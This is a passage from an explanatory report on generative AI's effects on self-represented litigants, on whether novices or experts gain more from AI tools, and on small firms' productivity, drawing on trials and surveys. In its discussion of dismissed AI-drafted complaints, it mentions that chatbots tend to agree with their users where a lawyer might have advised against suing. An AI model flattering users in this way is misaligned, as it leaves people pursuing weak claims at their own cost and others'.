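Georgetown Law objects that such detectors are unreliable, particularly on subjects they were not tested on and on the writing of people whose first language is not English. But only one of the older complaints was flagged, which is good evidence against frequent false alarms, because those complaints were also legal documents and some of their writers were presumably not native speakers. Detectors also miss AI text that someone has reworded, which would make the true share higher than the measured one. A better objection is that the sample mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by people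 without one, and probably has too few of the latter. (Georgetown Law mistakenly describes all 1,600 as self-represented.) The sample shows that AI-written complaints are increasing, but not how many self-represented people use AI.

Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers, in civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases under other federal laws, and scored each on three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some older complaints also scored high, so the useful figure is the increase over that baseline, which was 13.9 percentage points for freely written complaints and 4.3 points for those on a court's fill-in form, which leaves less room for AI prose.

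AI-flagged complaints are too few to account for the whole surge. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT appeared, up from 4,152, so about 35% of the later cases were additional. Even if none of the people with AI-flagged complaints would otherwise have sued, they would account for at most about two-fifths of the additional cases. AI could have contributed more in ways that don't show up in the text of a complaint, for example by telling people that they had a claim or by helping them fill in a form. The comparison is also rough, because the text analysis covers two groups of cases and the filing counts cover all self-represented cases.

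AI therefore very probably explains some of the increase, and possibly most of it. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that there is no evidence on whether AI produces lawsuits that would not otherwise have reached a court. Researchers could start by asking a random sample of self-represented plaintiffs how they decided to sue and whether they had first looked for a lawyer.

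### Getting into court and getting a result

A filed complaint is a form of access, and for some people it has value in itself, since somebody has to read it and respond. There is much less evidence that filing gets people money, a job back or a corrected credit report.

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son. None took the cases, so father and son drafted the complaints with AI. They have since partly defeated an attempt to have one of the suits thrown out. Zhong told Law360 that AI was "a game changer" for people without legal training. James Tyminski, a lawyer who defends businesses in Ohio, described an opponent who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski believed she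 would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

Shah and Levy found that outcomes had hardly changed overall. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law interprets the rise in settlements and the fall in losses as a sign that people may be doing better. That is possible, but dismissals also rose, and the data do not include what people received in settlements.

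The percentages were stable but the total grew, so settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from roughly 1,200 to more than 2,500. There were between two and three additional dismissals for every additional settlement. If the extra plaintiffs would otherwise have done nothing, hundreds of people a quarter gained a settlement they would not have had, but if they would otherwise have found a lawyer, some of them may have done worse.

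Cohen-Sasson's results look less favourable to AI. The AI-flagged complaints had more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words against 4.4 for other freely written complaints from the same period. They also came more often from people who had not appeared in the sample before (79.4% against 70.2%), which makes it less likely that a few habitual litigants filed them. Yet courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered.

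Cohen-Sasson offers several possible reasons. A chatbot can supply citations more easily than the specific facts a federal judge looks for. The effort of drafting used to discourage people with weak cases, and it no longer does. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, whereas a lawyer might have told them not to sue.

Some of the gap may instead come from the age of the cases. The study counts only cases that have ended, and flagged complaints are newer on average because AI use kept rising. The newest cases are included only if they ended quickly, often by dismissal. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by including only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended. Cohen-Sasson's study also found no significant difference in wins, but it had only 47 flagged cases with a clear judgment for one side, so it could hardly have detected one.

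The additional lawsuits do not seem to come mainly from the poorest people. Courts can let plaintiffs who cannot afford the filing fee sue without paying it in advance. The share of self-represented plaintiffs allowed to do this fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards, and it was about the same for flagged and unflagged complaints. A free chatbot may be most useful to people who, like Zhong, have education and time but no lawyer willing to take the case.

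### Who pays for the extra filings

Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405 no matter how much work the case creates, and most of that work falls on people other than the filer. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than the pre-AI average. The increase came partly from additional cases and partly from a rise in entries per case, from 16.9 to 23.3.

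Congress decides how many federal judges there are, so courts cannot hire more to keep up. Cases are not yet taking longer, which suggests that judges and their staff are either working more or spending less time on each document. Nobody has measured which. If they are spending less time on each document, other litigants are also worse off, because their cases get less careful attention.

Defendants also pay, usually by the hour, because a plaintiff with a chatbot can produce a 50-page motion in an afternoon and the defendant's lawyer has to read it and reply. The cost may be hardest to avoid for government agencies, which Shah and Levy expect to face many more such suits without a matching increase in staff. The defendant's law firm earns more from the extra work.

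Georgetown Law objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden, because AI may be the only legal help they can afford. It also points out that companies with lawyers are filing more cases, and that some appear to be using AI to sue over debts in bulk. Shah and Levy's data support part of this, since cases with lawyers also had 23% more docket entries than before. Both groups are therefore adding to the courts' work.

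Neither study covers state and local courts, which handle more than 90% of American civil cases. People without lawyers in these courts are often defendants, and Georgetown Law notes that the companies behind many debt cases count on winning by default. For a defendant who would otherwise have filed nothing, a plain answer drafted by a chatbot could prevent an automatic loss. Access to a chatbot may therefore be more likely to help people in these courts than in federal ones.

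## Whether novices or experts gain more from a tool

Chatbots have let people without a lawyer write professional-looking complaints, but courts still dismiss most of these complaints. In other kinds of work, AI has brought beginners close to the level of their best colleagues. Tools help people in two different ways, and each favours a different group.

Some tools show workers how the best of their colleagues do the job. A new support agent gains a lot from seeing how a top colleague would reply, while the top colleague gains little. Other tools produce a draft, a diagnosis or a piece of code that the user has to judge. People who can tell good output from bad gain more from these tools, and people who can't may produce worse work than they would have alone.

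### Tools that pass on good practice

The best-known evidence that AI helps novices most comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small firms' technical questions by online chat for a large American software company. During each chat, an AI tool suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developer built it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on the company's past conversations, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

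The company introduced the tool mostly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Only two people could run the training sessions, so agents on the same team got access at different times, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues use difference-in-differences. Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their customer satisfaction and the share of problems they solved fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

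Some of the improvement seems to have been real learning. During software outages, agents who had used the tool for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This was true of agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not of those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so these estimates are rough.

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in teaching. In spring 2024, the researchers ran a randomised trial with 783 tutors who taught maths by chat to American children in grades 3 to 6. To build the tool, they had asked experienced teachers to think aloud about pupils' mistakes and turned their reasoning into instructions for a language model. When a pupil got stuck, a tutor with the tool could press a button and choose from three suggested replies.

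Pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with tutors who did not. For the lowest-rated third of tutors, the tool raised the pass rate from 56% to 65%, and the gain shrank as tutors' ratings rose. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and less often gave generic praise. The researchers had planned to use end-of-year exam scores as their main outcome, but pupils switched tutors too often for that. They estimated that a full year with the tool would raise those scores by 0.024 standard deviations, a very small gain, though the tool cost only about $20 per tutor per year.

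Taxi drivers gained from a tool that predicted demand rather than generating text. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied an app in Japan that suggests routes where drivers are likely to find passengers. They could not assign the app at random, so they relied on passengers' destinations, which determine where drivers start looking for their next passenger. Drivers' familiarity with that area affected whether they turned the app on. Low-skilled drivers became 7% more productive and skilled drivers gained little, according to the University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025). The gap between the two groups narrowed by 14%.

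### Tools whose output the user has to judge

Programming shows nearly the opposite pattern. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They then compared each American developer's output as that developer's use of AI changed. An increase from no AI use to the average at the end of 2024, 29% of code, was associated with a 3.6% rise in contributions. Senior developers accounted for all of this rise. Their contributions rose by 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no significant gain. Yet the newest developers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

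Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot mistakes in it, but they didn't test this explanation. The study was observational, so developers may have used more AI in quarters when they had more work to do. Its count of contributions also doesn't measure their quality.

Experienced users do not always gain from a tool. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well, but believed it had made them faster. METR's later estimates could not reliably establish the current effect, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. Coding tools have improved a great deal since the trial, so it is now mainly useful as a warning that developers' own reports of time saved can be wrong.

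Researchers can test this more directly in medicine by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. After ten correct suggestions to build trust, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Expertise helped, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Nobody rated mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment does not show whether the advice did more good than harm. A real product would also presumably make fewer mistakes.

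*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found the same gradient for ear infections. Invented AI advice misled medical students most, and on the study's measure only doctors with at least 11 years' experience were not harmed overall. But expertise does not protect doctors fully. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

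The people most vulnerable to bad advice can also gain the most from good advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI tool were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was not, and inexperienced clinicians stood to benefit most. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed studies that compared experts with non-experts. Nine found that AI helped both groups about equally, six found a larger gain for non-experts and two found a larger gain for experts. In medicine, then, AI usually helps both groups equally or gives novices a modest advantage. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, emergency specialists also gained, improving by 42.6 points on the subtle cases.

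Who seems to gain also depends on what researchers score. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) had people prepare for a negotiation either by reading the case alone or with one of three AI interfaces. Without AI, people with more negotiating experience identified more of what mattered in the case. With any of the AI interfaces, experience no longer made a detectable difference. The score measured how much of the case people covered, which chatbots do well, and the participants were not professional negotiators.

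*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who did a data-analysis task with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Expertise affected whether the work was valid, and whether the worker could explain and defend it, more than it affected how complete the work looked. Experts broke the task into steps and questioned the agent's output, while novices tended to paste it in. A score for completeness would therefore make novices look closer to experts than they are.

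### Doing another profession's work

Companies would like AI to let staff do jobs outside their own training. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, describes a 2024 experiment at IG, a British online trading company. Web analysts at IG write articles about investing for its website. The researchers asked 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists to plan and write these articles. They randomly gave some participants the company's own AI tools.

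With AI, all three groups planned articles about equally well. The web analysts averaged 4.12 out of 5, the marketers 4.18 and the technologists 4.05. For the finished articles, the web analysts scored 3.96, the marketers 3.92 and the technologists 3.42. AI also cut the average planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22. The study had only 12 web analysts, split between those with and without AI, so there could be a real difference between them and the marketers despite their similar scores.

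The technologists often made good drafts worse. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that the technologists removed marketing language, shortened articles below the length that suits search engines and deleted the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist admitted to having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, call the gap between a person's own job and the new task "knowledge distance", and conclude that AI bridges short distances better than long ones. Rand nevertheless suggests that data scientists could move into marketing analysis with much less retraining. The planning scores partly support this, but the writing scores are evidence against it.

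Nurses have done better with heart ultrasound, which normally requires a trained sonographer. The specialised tool Caption Guidance gives live instructions for moving the probe and displays an image-quality meter. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients after a short course. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough for a basic assessment of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.

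Results outside hospitals are weaker. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* tested AI guidance on 181 people in rural and remote communities. Of the images taken, 72% from one position on the chest and 55% from another were good enough for diagnosis. The odds of a good-quality scan were almost four times higher when a doctor did the scanning, and scans improved after each user's first ten, so training and practice still mattered. Many of these studies lack a comparison group of novices scanning without AI, but *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports randomised trials in which guidance made novices' heart scans faster or better. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* notes that a cardiologist still interprets the images.

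### When AI takes over part of a job

A tool can also do part of the work and leave the rest to people. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, who worked with or without a custom-built chatbot. The chatbot dealt with customers first and filtered out those who weren't interested. Skilled agents gained because they could spend their time on promising customers. Less skilled agents took longer than before because they no longer had any easy cases.

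Autor and Thompson (2025) theorise in *Expertise* that automation's effect on pay depends on whether it takes over the easy or the difficult tasks in a job. A job usually combines both, and the same person has to do whatever isn't automated. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 30 hours a week entering transactions and 10 hours sorting out odd ones. If software enters the transactions, the bookkeeper spends the whole week on the odd ones. Someone who was slow at these could get by when they were a quarter of the job, but probably can't any more, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If software sorts out the odd transactions instead, more people can do the job and its pay falls.

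Their example is two occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly their easier tasks, while inventory clerks lost mostly their harder ones, such as working out prices, and were left with counting and stocking.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
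| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To see whether this holds more generally, Autor and Thompson compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 for 303 American occupations. They rated how specialised each task was by the words in its description, assuming that rare words tied to one field indicate expert work. In occupations that lost easier tasks, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. The opposite happened in occupations that lost expert tasks.

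The evidence is good for past automation, though it can't rule out every other cause. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks' jobs might have disappeared simply because firms needed no more of their work. Online shopping presumably increased demand for inventory clerks, but higher demand alone would normally have raised their pay too. The data also predate generative AI. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson argue that the same technology can make elite occupations harder to enter while opening others to more people.

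### Do visible errors explain who gains?

If the gains depend on how well users can judge a tool's output, novices should gain more when mistakes are easy for anyone to see, and experts should gain more when they are hard to see. The visibility column below is a rough judgement.

| Tool | User | What the tool supplies | How easily the user sees errors | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Support agents | Replies based on top performers' chats | Fairly easily, as the customer soon reacts | Least skilled (+36%), top agents not at all |
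| Tutor CoPilot | Maths tutors | Replies based on experienced teachers' reasoning | Wrong sums easily, poor teaching less so | Lowest-rated tutors (+9 points) |
| Taxi app | Taxi drivers | Predicted demand | Hardly at all | Low-skilled drivers (+7%) |
| Negotiation assistants | Mostly non-negotiators | Points to consider | Fairly easily, by checking the case | Inexperienced people caught up |
| IG's writing tools | Three professions | Outlines and drafts | Outlines easily, articles only with marketing knowledge | Marketers caught up, technologists did not |
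| Ultrasound guidance | Nurses | Live instructions and a quality meter | Easily | Untrained nurses |
| Coding tools, to 2024 | Programmers | Code | Partly, since flawed code can still run | Senior developers (+6.2%) |
| Simulated mammogram advice | Radiologists | A suggested rating | With difficulty | Not measured, but wrong advice hurt novices most |
| Sales chatbot | Sales agents | Screened customers | Hardly at all | Skilled agents |

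The explanation fits the IG, ultrasound, negotiation and mammogram results well. It does not fit the taxi drivers, who cannot know whether they would have found a passenger on another street. Novice drivers still gained because the app's advice only had to be better than their own guesses, and they didn't need to judge it.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Let s be the share of cases that a person gets right alone, a the share that the tool gets right, and d the share of the tool's errors that the person catches and fixes. If the person otherwise accepts the tool's answer, the gain from using it is

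a + (1 − a)d − s

Experts have a high s, which leaves them less to gain, and a high d, which helps them only when the tool is wrong. For example, suppose a novice gets 50% of cases right alone and catches 10% of the tool's errors, while an expert gets 80% right and catches 70%. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the novice gains 41 percentage points and the expert 17. With one that is right 40% of the time, the novice loses 4 points and the expert gains 2. At these invented values, experts gain more only if the tool is wrong more than half the time. Visibility therefore matters most for tools that often fail. This may be why novices more often have the larger gains in the medical studies, although wrong advice harms them more.

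*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group on realistic tasks, and found that AI improved their work on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult. A novice who gets good results on one task may therefore trust the tool too much on the next. In a Kenyan trial, an AI business adviser helped stronger entrepreneurs and left weaker ones worse off.

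The calculation also leaves out several things that happened in these studies. It assumes that people don't spoil correct output, but IG's technologists did. It ignores the time spent checking, which may partly explain why METR's experienced developers were slower. It also assumes that people who can catch errors always do. The best support agents could presumably have written better replies than the tool's, but they accepted its suggestions more and more often and the quality of their work slipped. In coding, beginners can at least see whether a program runs, so they should have gained something. They may have missed flaws that only show up later in a larger project, but the contribution data can't confirm that.

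Who gains can also depend on factors other than skill, such as specialty. Among doctors with AI scribes, those in primary care saved the most time.

Someone other than the user can judge a tool's output. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of a university course, favoured having a tutor check AI-written study materials before release over having students check them, especially in large introductory classes where students' preparation varies most. Experts can likewise check a specialised tool's output or the material it draws on.

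### Why a smaller gap in a trial may not shrink pay gaps

Outside a trial, the people who would gain most from a tool may never use it. Many low-skilled taxi drivers did not turn on the app, even though it would have helped them most. The University of Tokyo researchers thought some of these drivers might be reluctant to adopt new technology.

Suppose a tool makes novices 30% more productive and experts 10% more. If everyone uses it, the gap between them narrows. If 20% of novices and 80% of experts use it, novices become 6% more productive on average and experts 8%, so the gap widens slightly. Adoption can also favour juniors, who were the heavier users in the ChatGPT Enterprise records that Chatterji and colleagues studied. But a beginner whose firm doesn't buy a tool has to find one alone.

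Higher output also doesn't automatically raise pay. Managers at the support company estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's income, and agents earned them by meeting targets such as chats per hour. Novices who solve 36% more problems could earn bigger bonuses, unless the company raises the targets once everyone has the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they couldn't tell whether novices earned more.

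The trials compare people who already do the same job, or who try it for an afternoon, but much pay inequality is between jobs. If a support tool supplies what agents used to learn in six months, more people can do the work, and Autor and Thompson's theory predicts lower pay for all agents, including novices. People who could not have got the job before would still gain. Experienced agents would lose some of the extra pay their skill used to bring, although the trial did not measure this.

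Workers who can judge AI output do not necessarily earn more for it. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a position paper that draws on interviews with freelancers, reports that some clients now generate the work with AI and hire a freelancer to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. Clients seem to think almost anyone can make these corrections, even though finding mistakes in fluent output takes skill and time.

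Most of these studies tested tools that advise a person who stays in charge. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), a theoretical paper, predicts that such tools benefit the least knowledgeable people most, whereas AI that works on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable and produces more in total. The sales chatbot, which dealt with customers by itself, fits that prediction. If the prediction is right, the large gains for novices in customer support and tutoring are a poor guide to what happens when firms replace tools that make suggestions with agents that finish the task.

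## What small firms gain

A small firm can rarely afford its own lawyer, marketing department or night-time customer service team. Optimists say AI now lets such a firm buy some of these skills for the price of a subscription. Jennifer Wood, a partner at the accounting firm Bonadio Group, told CFO Dive that AI would let smaller firms match the quality of larger ones at a lower cost. *The Digital Advantage for Small Businesses*, an online survey of 4,004 small-business leaders by the advocacy group Connected Commerce Council, found that 62% said AI can level the competitive playing field.

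Small firms may gain less from AI than large firms, which can buy the same subscription but spread the set-up cost over more work, and which have more data and staff who can work out where the tool helps. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used a yearly survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4%. The gains came mainly at medium and large firms, and were larger where firms had also invested in software, data or training. But the survey ran from 2019 to 2024 and asked about "big data analytics and artificial intelligence", so many of these systems probably depended on a company's own data, which small firms have little of. A chatbot that works on the first day might suit them better.

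Few studies measure what happens to a small firm's income when it gets such a tool. The most informative one took place in Kenya.

### A business adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 640 Kenyan business owners, run between May and November 2023. Two-thirds of the owners worked in food, clothing or farming, and their average profit was 19,550 shillings a month, roughly $140 at the time. The researchers gave 322 of them an AI adviser that answered questions on WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to free business guides, which they seem to have ignored.

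The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4, with standing instructions from the researchers to act as a business mentor to Kenyans with limited resources, offer three to five practical strategies for each question and avoid costly ones. The owner could then type a number to get more detail on a strategy. Owners still had to supply the context and check the advice. The researchers encouraged them to describe their business in detail and warned them that the adviser could be wrong.

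The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were in the weaker half before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those in the stronger half may have done more than 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain. After a correction for testing several results at once, the p-value (the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the adviser did nothing) was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain.

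Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. When the researchers asked owners what they had changed, about 41% of the weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 points higher among those with it. Stronger owners did not turn to discounts and advertising more often when they had the adviser, and they described more unusual changes. One cyber café owner added a small salon beside the café and, on the adviser's suggestion, found another source of power for blackouts.

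Discounts are easy to introduce and can be expensive. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount halves its profit on each sale. It then has to sell twice as many to make the same total profit.

Two of the published conversations show how differently owners could treat the advice. A fast-food seller from the stronger half, who worked beside a minibus terminus among many similar stalls, asked how to get ahead of them. The adviser suggested unusual dishes, a loyalty scheme and community events. The owner objected that special dishes would raise prices for customers with little money, and that community events might cost too much. The adviser then proposed cheaper versions. A milk seller from the weaker half, who had not yet found a reliable supplier, followed a suggestion to sell other dairy products and later reported that yoghurt hadn't worked. Other owners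 in each half may have behaved differently.

The HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* concludes that the advantage comes from telling good advice from bad. That fits the evidence from radiologists and programmers, but money may matter too. An owner with healthy profits can afford to stock a new product or build a salon, while a discount needs no cash in advance. The trial randomised access to the adviser, not judgement or savings, so it can't fully separate the effects of judgement and money.

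The owners were also not typical. Their average age was 26, more than half had finished college, and over a third already used ChatGPT at least once a week. Some owners in the comparison group therefore also had AI advice, which would make the adviser's effect look smaller than it was. Newer models may also ask better questions before they suggest anything.

### Showing firms where AI could help

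Another trial suggests that some small firms can learn where to use AI. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) covers 515 high-growth start-ups. All received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

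The start-ups that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks than those that did not. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, which matters to small firms that struggle to raise money. One start-up went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks. It used AI to check compliance and price bids without hiring technical staff, which is close to what optimists predict.

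The gains were largest among the top tenth of start-ups, so most probably did not see their revenue nearly double. Suppose ten start-ups earn $10,000 each. If one grows to $100,000 and the other nine stay the same, average revenue rises to 1.9 times its original level. The start-ups were also young and ambitious, and had less to reorganise than an established shop or plumbing firm. Both groups had the same tools, so the trial measured the value of ideas about using AI, not of AI itself.

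### Accountants who serve small firms

Many small businesses pay an outside accountant instead of employing one, so AI may reach them through the accountant. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms. The transaction data came from a company that sells AI-based accounting software.

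Accountants who used generative AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. However, CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) reports no significant difference between the two groups in the number of unique clients overall, so AI users seem to have dealt with the same clients more often. They also reported 21% more billable hours, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*, so clients who pay by the hour could get larger bills.

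The clearest benefit to the clients was speed. Firms whose accountants used AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, about two weeks after the end of the month instead of three. An owner who learns a week earlier that a large customer hasn't paid has an extra week to chase the money. The records were also 12% more detailed, measured by the number of accounts used to sort transactions. More detailed records aren't necessarily more accurate, though, and nobody measured whether the clients made more money.

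These comparisons are between accountants who use AI and accountants who don't. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that only about 10% of those surveyed used it in their daily routines and another 10% had never tried it, so each group has around 28 people. Choi and Xie acknowledge that the firms chose whether to use AI, and a well-run practice might both adopt new software and close its books early. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) describes a small pilot experiment in which Choi and Xie assigned AI help at random, and accountants with the help sorted transactions faster and more accurately. The time saved on routine work is therefore fairly believable, but the 55% and the 7.5 days could partly reflect which accountants use AI.

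Experienced accountants relied on AI more than junior ones did for simple jobs such as sorting transactions, and less for accruals, which are income and costs recorded before any money changes hands. When the software gave a suggestion a low confidence score, senior staff tended to step in, while juniors more often accepted it and gained less from the software, according to Stanford GSB. A small business that drops its accountant and does its own books with AI would lose the person most likely to notice a mistake.

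### Selling on an online marketplace

Online shops record every sale, so researchers can measure a tool's effect on revenue directly. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report on randomised experiments at a large international shopping platform, most of whose sellers are small businesses. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business. It supplied detailed sales data for five:

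| What AI did | What it replaced or improved | Change in sales | Whose products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | +16.3% | The platform's own |
| Interpreted search requests | Basic translation | +2.9% | The platform's and other sellers' |
| Wrote product descriptions | Human descriptions, or none | +2.1% | The platform's own |
| Wrote phone notifications | Messages written by staff | +1.6% (not significant) | The platform's and other sellers' |
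| Wrote titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (not significant) | The platform's and other sellers' |

The platform tested the chatbot and the descriptions only on products it sold itself. The chatbot result still looks promising for small sellers, who often can't answer customers in several languages either. The English descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products that previously had fewer than 50 words of text, while products with fuller text showed no significant gain. A small seller with bare listings would presumably benefit more than a large one with copywriters, but the experiment included neither.

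Three of the experiments included outside sellers. The estimated gains were often larger for smaller and newer sellers, but most of the differences could have been due to chance. The evidence on shoppers is firmer. Newer and less active customers, and those who had spent less, increased their purchases the most. Two of the researchers had consulted for the platform and another had worked there, though they reported the disappointing results as well as the good ones.

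### Why surveys find more growth among AI users

Surveys of small firms are much more positive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) reports that 66% of small businesses use AI, and that users are at least 7 percentage points more likely than non-users to report growth in sales, profit and staff. The Chamber calls AI a "job growth engine" because 47% say it is creating jobs, while 6% say it lets them cut staff. In the Census Bureau's survey, by contrast, only about 2% of firms using AI said it had increased their employment in the previous six months.

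The Chamber's comparison cannot show that AI caused the growth, since firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI. Suppose an AI tool has no effect on growth, and 500 of 1,000 small firms will grow this year. If 70% of those 500 buy the tool and 62% of the others do, AI use will still be more common among the growing firms.

| | Buy the tool | Don't buy it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
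| Growing firms | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Other firms | 310 | 190 | 500 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |
| Share that grow | 53% | 44% | 50% |

The users are nine points more likely to grow, a wider gap than the Chamber's minimum of seven, although the tool is useless. The gap would still be about seven points if the tool were slightly harmful and stopped ten of the 350 growing users from growing.

The Chamber's other results make this explanation more plausible. Businesses that use two or more technology platforms of any kind are about 10 percentage points more likely to report growth than "low-tech" ones. That gap is at least as large as the smallest gap for AI, so growing firms may buy more technology in general.

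The European data give a rough idea of how large the distortion can be. Firms that used AI had about 20% higher labour productivity than those that didn't, but Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI itself raised productivity by 4%. They matched each European firm with American firms of the same size and sector and with similar investment, management and finances, then used the American firms' adoption rate to predict the European firm's. A Portuguese furniture maker's good year can't cause American furniture makers to buy AI, so this removes much of the selection. It doesn't remove all of it, because a worldwide furniture boom could raise both productivity in Portugal and AI use in America.

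Selection can also hide a real benefit, for example if struggling firms buy AI as a last resort. The Kenyan trial avoided selection bias in both directions because it assigned the adviser at random.

### When rivals use the same tool

A randomised trial can overstate what small firms will gain in the long run, because it usually gives the tool to only some of them. Suppose that bookkeepers in a town charge each client $300 a month for work that costs them $250, including their own time. A new tool cuts the cost to $200, so the first bookkeeper to buy it makes a profit of $100 per client instead of $50. Once the others have it, they compete for clients by lowering their prices, until the price is about $250. Each client then saves $50 a month, and bookkeepers with the tool are back to a profit of $50 per client, while any without it make no profit. In this example AI is worth buying even though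 it leaves no bookkeeper better off in the end. In practice the price might take years to fall, since small businesses don't change bookkeepers often.

*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that the number of new small firms rose after ChatGPT's release in areas with strong AI skills, measured by local AI patents. The effect disappeared when the researchers labelled areas as strong in AI at random, so it was probably not a fluke of the sample. Areas with many AI patents may still have been growing for other reasons. If AI caused the increase, it helped founders, who could start a business with fewer skilled hires, but gave existing small firms more rivals.

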